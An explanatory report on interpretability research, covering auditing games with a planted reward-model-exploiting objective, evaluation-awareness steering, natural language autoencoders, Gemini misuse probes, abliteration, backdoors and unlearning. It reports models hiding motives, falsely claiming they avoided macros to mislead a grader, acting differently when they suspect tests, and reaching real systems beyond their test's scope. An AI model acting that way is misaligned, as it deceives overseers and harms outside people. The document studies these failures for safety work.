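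A language model can't be tested on every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Compact proofs are also difficult because many small errors remain after researchers explain a model's main mechanism. These errors may largely cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up, so a good explanation of a large model could still fail this test. Researchers can also prove only properties they can define mathematically, which is easy for "picks the largest number" but not for "is honest".

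### Can AI agents do the work, and who checks them?

Even a modestly complete explanation of a large model would take far more labour than people can supply. A researcher may need one to two hours to label a single attribution graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the graphs instead. It cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40–80 features and 60 cents for one with nearly 600.

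They tested it on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using graphs from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In 97 cases, GPT-5 mini found a group of features for the state or country in the middle step. It overlooked such features in two others, and the graph for the remaining question didn't contain any. Suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

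The 97 is less impressive than it seems, because GPT-5 mini had access to each question and its training data presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that researchers had already found.

Patel and colleagues also found that, for 15 graphs, GPT-5 mini's groups were at least as easy to interpret as groups people had made. A language model scored the groups, and Heap and colleagues had shown that such scores can be high even for random networks. Random groups of features scored far lower here, so the scores were measuring something, but a group can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it.

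*ADAG* (2026), by the researchers who studied the verb circuit, describes a system that groups neurons by what drives them and what they affect. This approach relies less on the labeller's general knowledge because the evidence for each group comes from the model's own computation.

AI agents can also look for mechanisms nobody has asked about. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini label graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, which would have taken people at least 1,000 hours at the usual rate. Another model chose ten for review, and the researchers found two interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the prompt didn't mention water, and Gemma went on to write about a fork of the Flathead River. This may be a sign of planning, but the researchers would have to change those features to test that.

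Experiments like that are also the best way to check an agent's work. They are especially useful because AI-written descriptions can be fluent and wrong, as when an NLA describes thoughts that an activation doesn't contain. An agent that claims to have found the Texas features can predict what the model will answer after someone swaps them for the California ones. An ordinary program can then compare the prediction with the result, without using another language model as a judge. People would still have to choose experiments that could prove the agent wrong.

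People could also check a random sample of labels. If they examined 300 and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the labels were wrong. For a model with 1.6 million neurons, that could still mean about 16,000 wrong labels. A random sample would also probably miss mistakes concentrated in the few neurons that matter most, which could happen because rare concepts are hard to describe or because the AI system writing the labels deliberately mislabeled those neurons.

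## Whether looking inside has revealed failures that other tests missed

A correct explanation of a model makes it safer only if developers learn something they would otherwise have learned later, at greater cost or not at all. A fair test therefore compares internal methods with black-box methods given the same time and money. Finding a flaw by studying a model's activations for a month is not much of an achievement if a tester could have found it in an afternoon by asking the right questions. In the shutdown case, reading and rewriting text was enough.

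The timing of the discovery also matters. Developers who detect a failure under way, such as an agent cheating on a task, can stop it and look for the cause. Predicting a failure means recognising that a model will misbehave under certain conditions before it has done so. Amodei wants his scan to predict failures, which is much harder to demonstrate than detecting them. Someone has to state the prediction in advance, and then the failure has to happen or developers have to provoke it safely.

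### An auditing game with four teams

In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model and others look for it without knowing what it is. In the best-known example, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective that would produce many odd behaviors (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, which imitates how people rate answers. Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about a fictional Oxford study that found 52 biases in reward models. Reward models supposedly preferred recipes with chocolate, for example, and gave lower scores to answers that advised people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide the reason. It also began to exploit the other five, and even new biases described in a prompt. It had apparently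 learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

Three teams of auditors had the model's weights and a large sample of its training data, in which about 1 document in 10,000 discussed the invented biases. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model.

| Team | Access | How the team found the motive | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model bias | 1.5 | 1.5 |
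| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Revealing prompts, then a similar SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Revealing prompts, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

The researcher in Team 1 entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features active at the final full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one for reward-model bias, and the texts that activated it most strongly included the planted documents.

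The 90 minutes this took partly reflect how Marks and colleagues formed the teams. They had planned only one team with SAEs, but one member solved the problem before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up. That person became Team 1, and everyone who hadn't seen the solution became Team 2. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest result from a larger group. Team 2 had lost its fastest member, but it is still striking that Team 3 needed only a third as many researcher-hours without SAEs.

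Team 3 had access to the weights but never used them. Its members wrote the beginning of the model's answer, ending with "I should remember not to mention", and had the model complete it hundreds of times. Some completions mentioned reward models and the Oxford study, which gave the team good search terms.

Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler tool could have replaced Team 1's SAE. They entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which looks for texts with a similar meaning, and a planted document came 20th in the results. The search didn't use the audited model, so it can't have revealed anything hidden inside it. The SAE may have worked in much the same way, by matching one text about misbehaving AI with others.

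SAEs did better when the input contained no such hint. The reward-model features were also active when the model put chocolate in a recipe, a case in which semantic search usually failed. In 100 ordinary conversations, 83 features were active more than 90% of the time at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and two of them concerned reward-model bias. An auditor could read 83 features in a morning. But the researchers ran these tests after they knew the answer, and concluded that they would need more blind trials to know how much SAEs help in practice.

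The game also didn't test whether internal methods work without the training data. Every team with the data succeeded, and the only team without it had no access to the weights either. This is a serious gap, since a goal a model develops by itself may not appear in its training data.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its suspicions

In 2025, Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that nobody had deliberately corrupted, and published the results in the model's system card, which reports its safety tests. Misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% on the existing tests, which could mean either that the model behaved well or that it recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

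Recent Claude models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, so researchers could identify this problem without looking inside the models. The steering let researchers estimate how much the suspicion mattered.

However, the subtraction may have done more than remove suspicion. For its later audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic built such vectors from the difference in activations between a prompt that announced a test and a similar prompt that didn't. A prompt about a test may also activate concepts such as rules, supervision and caution. If the vector includes some of these, subtracting it could make a model more reckless without changing whether it treats the situation as real. Any large change to a model's activations can also make it behave erratically.

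A good control is to subtract random vectors of the same size. If they raised the rate to a hypothetical 3%, only about five of the eight percentage points would be due to what the evaluation vector represents. Researchers could also make the tests more realistic, without changing the activations, and see whether misbehaviour increases by a similar amount. This black-box method often takes fewer resources, but it is hard to know when a test is realistic enough without a way to measure the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

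Even if steering removed only suspicion, the 8% would not predict behavior in everyday use, because these tests put models in situations that encourage misbehavior. The result is still one of the best examples of what internal methods can add, because it showed that a perfect score was less reassuring than it looked before the model had caused any harm.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

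Researchers had to think of evaluation awareness before they could steer against it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that doesn't require anyone to choose a concept beforehand.

They start with three copies of the model they want to study. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The second, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The third, the reconstructor, sees only these paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation:

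activation h → description z → rebuilt activation ĥ

Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to minimize the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which favours descriptions that let the reconstructor get closest to the original.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these summaries before the main training began. They measure success by

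1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 is perfect. The summaries alone bring the score to about 0.3–0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that looks like English. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

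### What NLAs added to real audits

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the user were a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

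In another test of the same model, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the sum before it used the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

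The case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview is more worrying. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model hadn't written anything about doing so.

In all three cases, people could see the fault without looking inside the model. The Russian answers were obvious, automated behavioural tests had caught the misreported sum, and anyone who compared the program with its instructions would have noticed the macro. The NLA didn't detect these failures first, but it suggested causes and motives, which is useful because a misreported sum could be a harmless quirk or a sign of dishonesty.

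Unspoken evaluation awareness is a better candidate for something that other tests miss. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of it in 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, though the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations the researchers tried, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion.

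These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the whole response if the description of even one token referred to a test. If the descriptions were independent, only about 0.35% of them would need to mention a test to produce the 16%, because

1 − (1 − 0.0035)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.16

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only for comparisons. The comparison with real conversations is fairly convincing, because the same kind of count gave a much lower figure for those conversations. In a separate sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.

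A model can also recognise a benchmark without behaving differently. It might notice that a programming problem comes from SWE-bench and still solve it as it would any other. The 26% figure is therefore less important for safety than the result for Sonnet 4.5, where researchers measured a change in behaviour.

On one test, the NLA did worse than a grader that read the model's text, flagging fewer responses. In this test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and has an opportunity to blackmail him. Most of the 50 random tokens fell outside the short passage in which the model voiced its suspicion. More troublingly, even the descriptions of tokens right beside that passage didn't mention the suspicion.

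### Invented details and a missing answer key

NLA descriptions often contain falsehoods. One description of a rhyme about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that true statements were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. More training didn't reduce the rate of false statements.

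Nobody can check a claim about the model's reasoning the way they can check a claimed quotation against the prompt. The verbalizer may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. This is more worrying because its training starts with summaries that Opus 4.5 wrote by imagining what another model would be thinking, so it learns to write plausible thoughts before its training rewards accuracy.

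The researchers looked for indirect confirmation of evaluation awareness by comparing tests with real use, steering the model towards or away from suspicion, and having Claude rewrite 11 tests to be more realistic. The rate of evaluation awareness measured by the NLA changed in the expected direction when they steered the model. It was never higher on a rewritten test than on the original, although several of the differences were too small to mean much.

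This is good evidence that the rate reflects how much a situation resembles a test. It is weaker evidence that the model believed it was being tested, because a verbalizer that inferred "this is a test" from test-like material in the activation would give similar results. The steering experiment is more informative because it keeps the prompt the same, but it relies on a second internal method with uncertain side effects.

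One experiment gives more direct evidence that a description can capture something the model uses. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. This vector made the model give odd numbers more often and had a larger effect than a random vector. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

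Developers could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that a model might realize it was a test only when asked, or might lie. These objections are sensible, but comparing the two methods on the same conversations would be more convincing.

### The auditing game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the hidden motive to test whether an auditor could identify the motive without the model's training data. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

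This comparison fills the gap that the four human teams left, because the auditor and the model stayed the same and only the tools changed. It is probably the clearest evidence so far that looking inside can reveal something other methods miss. In a typical success, the auditor prompted the model until it added chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that linked this to known reward-model biases.

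The success rate is still low. At 13.5% per attempt, developers would need about 16 independent audits for a 90% chance that at least one was right:

1 − 0.865¹⁶ ≈ 0.90

On average, they would then have two correct reports and 14 wrong ones, and no answer key to tell them apart.

The researchers also benefited from hindsight, because they trained this NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Another NLA, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs.

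NLAs gave no advantage when the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training. It often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. NLAs helped again when the auditor could search all the training data, because it tended to search data from later stages, which didn't include those documents. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the game.

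Auditors with different tools may also have unequal budgets. The main training of an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would require generating about five million tokens. A black-box auditor could hold many more conversations with the model for the same money.

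### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

In auditing games, researchers need to plant a flaw in a model so they can check the auditors' answers. They call the flawed model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, investigated whether the way researchers plant a flaw makes it unrealistically easy to find.

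They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military topics. They used seven training methods. Six added training to a finished model, using example conversations, documents about the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, included the quirk in one stage of the model's original training.

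The researchers trained 61 models in these ways. They trained another 96 by distillation, in which a model learns a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that has it. They tried to make models with the same quirk show it about equally often, since a more frequent quirk might be easier to find regardless of the training method.

They then applied four internal methods, mostly to text that had nothing to do with the quirk. One of these methods was the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How often it led an AI investigator to the quirk depended greatly on the training:

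| How the model acquired its quirk | Average accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods | 41.1% |
| The realistic method only | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a trained model | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model trained afterwards on pairs of answers | 6.0% |

The realistic method also came last or second to last in nearly every comparison that used steering. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed from one quirk, model and tool to the next. Mixing in unrelated data, which should make a quirk harder to find, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose in two and barely changed in four. If a researcher tests a tool on a single model organism, the result could therefore depend heavily on which one they choose.

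The best results generally required comparing the model's activations with those of a copy without the quirk. Developers may have no such copy if a flaw arises during a model's main training.

This supports the suspicion that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, but doesn't prove it. The models had only about a billion weights each, and a dangerous goal that influences much of what a model does might leave clearer traces than a preference for Italian food. The low scores after distillation show that the difficulty of finding flaws varies, but natural flaws may not arise the way distilled ones do.

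In the same study, an investigator who read the models' ordinary answers to unrelated prompts found almost nothing, while the internal methods sometimes revealed the quirk from similar material. However, asking these models for dinner ideas would soon have revealed their preference for Italian food.

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that planting a flaw may also make a model less coherent and less capable, in which case a tool could be detecting that damage instead of the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that a model keeps its abilities and that its activations still look natural. According to its survey of earlier work, Marks and colleagues reported only how often the model in their auditing game showed the intended behaviour. It is therefore hard to tell whether NLAs would succeed as well on a model that had developed a motive by itself as they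 did on that one.

### Failures in the real world

People found some of the most serious failures of 2026 by reading what models had done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

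Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts with AI agents. The fourth happened in January 2026 but was not found until August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

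The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that Anthropic's researchers had audited with NLAs. This is only weak evidence against NLAs, because they can only describe the passages that someone selects. But generating 500 tokens of description for every token in 481 million transcripts is infeasible, so searching the text was the only practical option.

The UK AI Security Institute also observed misconduct directly, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

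Anthropic did have some warning. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and the company's earlier system cards had described both tendencies. But those descriptions were much less specific than a prediction that a model would break into a stranger's computer. Both tendencies also show up in what models write and do.

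There seems to be no public example of researchers predicting a serious real-world failure from a model's internals before it happened. In the closest case, the audit of Sonnet 4.5, researchers predicted more misbehaviour in general rather than a particular failure. The record may slightly understate the value of internal methods, because a flaw that developers find and fix early doesn't lead to an incident.

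METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined how much a developer can conclude from all its evidence together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

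Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR made no redactions and didn't change its conclusions.

Internal evidence probably contributed little to METR's agreement. Anthropic based its argument partly on the limits of what its models could do covertly, experience with earlier models and training methods, and monitoring. Evidence from activations is relevant mainly to another part of the argument, the assessment of whether the current models are aligned. If METR agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it would have reached much the same conclusion without that evidence, and the conclusion will become less reassuring as models improve. Anthropic also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It can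 use NLAs to help compare tests, but not yet to measure how often a model believes that a test is real.

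## Whether understanding the internals helps to change or monitor behaviour

Even when looking inside a model reveals nothing new, it might help developers deal with a problem they already know about. They can monitor the model's activations for signs of the problem while people are using the model, change the activations to prevent it, or use what they know about the activations to train the model differently. The simpler alternatives are, respectively, to have another language model read the conversation, to give the model instructions in a prompt, and to fine-tune the model (train it further) on better examples.

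### Probes in Gemini

Methods that use a model's internals have had their clearest practical success in monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind drew on this work when it deployed such probes in the public versions of Gemini.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives a prompt of n tokens the score

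score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

Each x is the list of activations for one token at a layer in the middle of the model. Training on prompts labelled harmful or harmless finds the direction w that best separates the two groups. If a new prompt scores above a threshold, the developer can block it or examine it more closely without needing to know what the direction represents.

Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. Having a second, equally capable language model read every request could double the cost of the service. Gemini already computes its activations to answer a request, so a probe adds only a small calculation. The best probes classified prompts about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and more accurately than the smaller 2.5 Flash Lite.

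Averaging scores over all the tokens can hide an attack in a long prompt. Suppose each attack token scores 5 and each harmless token scores −1 (both figures are invented). A 40-token prompt with 10 attack tokens averages 0.5, which is above a threshold of zero. If an attacker puts the same 10 tokens in a 10,000-token document, the average is −0.994, almost the same as for a harmless document. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the highest score of any token, or the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens. Both would still be 5 in the example. These designs let the researchers train on short prompts. Training on long ones cost more than ten times as much and gave similar results.

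The researchers did better still by combining a probe with a language model. They trusted the probe when its score was very low or very high, and sent only the other prompts to Flash. Since the probe takes almost no compute, the combination's compute, as a fraction of what Flash alone would use, is roughly the share of prompts sent to Flash. A version that sent 8% of prompts to Flash made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, and one that used about a fiftieth of Flash's compute still did better than Flash.

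These comparisons have wide margins of error. Their error rate also gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, so a company more worried about missed attacks might rank the methods differently. Jailbreaks and long exchanges with a user remain difficult, and the probes did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts. Still, a large company uses the probes on real traffic because they are cheaper than the alternative, which is true of few other interpretability tools.

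### Do readable features make better detectors?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a classifier built on SAE features did worse than an ordinary probe at recognising disguised harmful requests. The result comes from one task, and the SAE might have lacked the right features.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE-based probes on 113 datasets, under conditions that should have favoured them, such as very few examples, many wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. The SAE-based probes won on some datasets. But in practice people try several methods and keep the one that does best on held-out data, and adding SAEs to those methods brought no consistent improvement. This counts against SAEs more than a lower average score would, because it means people couldn't reliably tell in advance when an SAE would help.

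Readable parts are more likely to be useful when there are no labelled examples. When Shone and Dunlap used neurons as detectors, a Claude agent or a simple search picked the neurons from their descriptions and the passages that activated them, without any training. The neurons' lead over keyword search therefore matters, even though trained classifiers usually do better, because a developer who hears about a new kind of misuse may have only a description of it. However, a language model can also work from a description, either by classifying text directly or by writing a few hundred examples to train a probe, so the neurons' advantage might last only a few hours.

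### Steering compared with asking

As a formula, steering along a vector v with strength α is

new x = x + αv

The obvious alternative is to ask the model for the behaviour. *AxBench* (2025) compares the two, along with fine-tuning, by having a model follow ordinary instructions while working in a given concept. For example, it might have to write a poem that brings in baseball. Another language model grades each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept, and the grades combine into

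overall = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A response with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall. If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0, so a steering vector scores poorly if it makes the model repeat "baseball" until the poem is incoherent.

Prompting was by far the most effective method, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions, but accept that it is the one that matters for most practical purposes.

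Jørgensen and Hansen also suspected that SAEs had scored too low on the benchmark because their features were poorly labelled. They matched features in an SAE for Gemma 2 with the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature from 20 options, whereas the original benchmark had used the same strength for all features. With these changes, SAE steering did nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, though prompting was still better.

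This corrects the original result, but it loses much of the appeal of SAEs because the labels now come from examples that people have tagged. The selection of features also helps the results, since Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features and kept those that matched a tag well. A developer usually starts with a concept and may find that the SAE has no good feature for it.

Part of the problem is that a feature can respond to a concept without doing much to produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen filtered features partly by how strongly they affect the output. In a note from the same Anthropic collection as Ayonrinde and Lindsey's, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results at a lab meeting. If the finding holds up, it would be a modest example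 of how knowing something about the mechanism can save researchers from testing each feature by trial and error.

Prompting isn't always an option, even if it does well on benchmarks. Telling a model that nobody is testing it could make it more suspicious, which is one reason Anthropic used steering in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users can also write prompts that override a developer's instructions, but they can't directly remove a vector that the developer adds to the activations.

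### What steering damages

Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the direction in their activations that leads them to refuse requests. These models will do almost anything they are asked. Safety researchers did not intend this use, but it shows that a single direction can control an important behaviour.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues asked how people who download such a model could protect themselves if its uploader had also planted a backdoor. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion weights. They built a steering vector from the six questions behind Anthropic's probes, which had detected the trigger for insecure code almost perfectly. This vector worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across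 a whole family of models without breaking the models.

A direction that is good for detecting a backdoor can therefore be useless for controlling the model's behaviour. It may reflect a by-product of the backdoor rather than its cause. A vector built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who knew the trigger could probably avoid it.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A steered model may need to produce only one letter to answer a multiple-choice question, but in a long answer it continues from its own text, including any odd words it has already written. Researchers should therefore read some of a steered model's longer answers before reporting that steering left its abilities intact.

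One way to limit the damage is to intervene less often. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, hosts a demonstration of "activation capping" made with Anthropic. It uses the direction that Lindsey's group found for the Assistant character, and changes the activations only when they drift past a limit. In the demonstration, a capped version of Llama 70B gives less harmful and less sycophantic answers than the ordinary version.

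### Changing what a model learns

Steering a finished model doesn't change the model itself, so it has to be repeated every time the model runs. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used the same kind of vector during training. To get a vector for flattery, they had a language model write prompts that encouraged flattery and prompts that discouraged it, then subtracted the average activation for the candid answers from the average for the flattering ones. They used the same method for malice and for making things up.

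They then fine-tuned two small models on a range of datasets, some full of bad answers, and measured how far each model moved along the vectors. This movement correlated strongly with how much the model showed the trait afterwards (0.76 to 0.97), accounting for roughly 58% to 94% of the variation. A developer could use this to screen data before training a model on it.

Counter-intuitively, the group also found that it could prevent the change by adding the vector for the bad trait during training. Suppose flattering examples would push a model three units along the flattery vector. If the researchers supply those three units, training pushes the weights much less towards flattery. When they remove the vector after training, most of the flattery disappears. This method preserved the models' general abilities better than training normally and then steering against the trait.

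A version of this works without looking inside the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to show the unwanted trait while they fine-tuned it on the bad examples. When they removed the instruction, the model showed less of the trait than one trained in the ordinary way. As with steering, a written instruction does much of what the vector does and takes only a few seconds to write, although the vector has the advantage that it can be set to any strength.

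Concept ablation fine-tuning is harder to imitate with a prompt. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) developed it for cases such as emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They first find directions in the activations, using an SAE or a standard statistical method, and read the texts that activate each one. If a direction seems to represent something they don't want the model to learn from, they remove it throughout fine-tuning:

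new x = x − (v · x)v

Here v has length 1. If x is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so later parts of the model can't use the first number. The model has to learn the task some other way. After training, it runs with nothing removed. The method cut misaligned answers by a factor of ten without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task it was trained on.

This is a better argument for readable directions than most of the work on detection. Someone had to look at each direction and judge what it meant, but Casademunt and colleagues didn't need labelled examples of the behaviour they wanted to prevent. They also didn't need to know how the model computed each direction.

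Developers who have the training data can also look for the examples that cause an unwanted behaviour. The research institute Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had done this with Ai2's open data and software for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual examples, and tested targeted fixes that kept the broader improvements. Preventing a fault this way should be more durable than steering, since the model never learns it and nothing in the training rewards evading a detector.

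### Did the model forget, or only stop answering?

Companies want to remove dangerous knowledge from models after training, a process researchers call unlearning. Multiple-choice questions are the usual test of whether it worked. WMDP-cyber, for instance, has 1,987 four-option questions on cybersecurity, so a model with none of the tested knowledge should score about 25% by guessing. Some unlearned models come close to this.

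Shone and Dunlap examined 23 publicly available models that had undergone unlearning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes how they left out the answer letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

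Right answers are sometimes easier to guess from their wording, and testing a model that had never learned any cybersecurity would show how often this happens. But experiments on the models' internals also suggest that some of the knowledge remained after unlearning. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some right answers rank first again. Two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted activations in one direction whenever the text was about cybersecurity. Removing only that direction raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

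Comparing neurons before and after unlearning suggested that the methods hid the knowledge in two ways. Some methods, including those with the most convincing test scores, seem to have turned cybersecurity text into a trigger that disrupts the model's computation, much like a backdoor. Others, including one that trains a model to make dangerous text less likely, let the model compute the answer but suppress it in the last few layers, partly by making neurons that are active on all text 3 to 50 times as active.

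Researchers had already found evidence of hidden knowledge without studying neurons. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. They then asked about other facts that nobody could deduce from the first set, and accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. The comparison of answer probabilities also uses only the model's outputs. So black-box methods were enough to show that the knowledge was still there, and studying the neurons helped explain how the training had hidden it. That explanation could help people design better unlearning methods, though nobody seems to have used it that way yet.

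Deleting a fact completely may also be difficult because models spread facts over many neurons. In the companion study by Shone and Dunlap, removing 15 of the 18 test facts took between 44 and 273 neurons per fact, according to 凤凰网. When the researchers altered the neurons that help a model recall the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it answered Borges instead of García Márquez. Removing enough neurons to delete one dangerous fact risks damaging harmless knowledge that relies on the same neurons.

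*Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes another approach, which uses an SAE to hold dangerous features at a fixed value only under certain conditions, preserving more of the model's harmless knowledge than an earlier SAE method did. The weights don't change, so the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. Clamping may be good enough for a company that runs the model on its own computers, because users can't turn the clamp off. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without it.

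### How much of the gain needed a mechanism?

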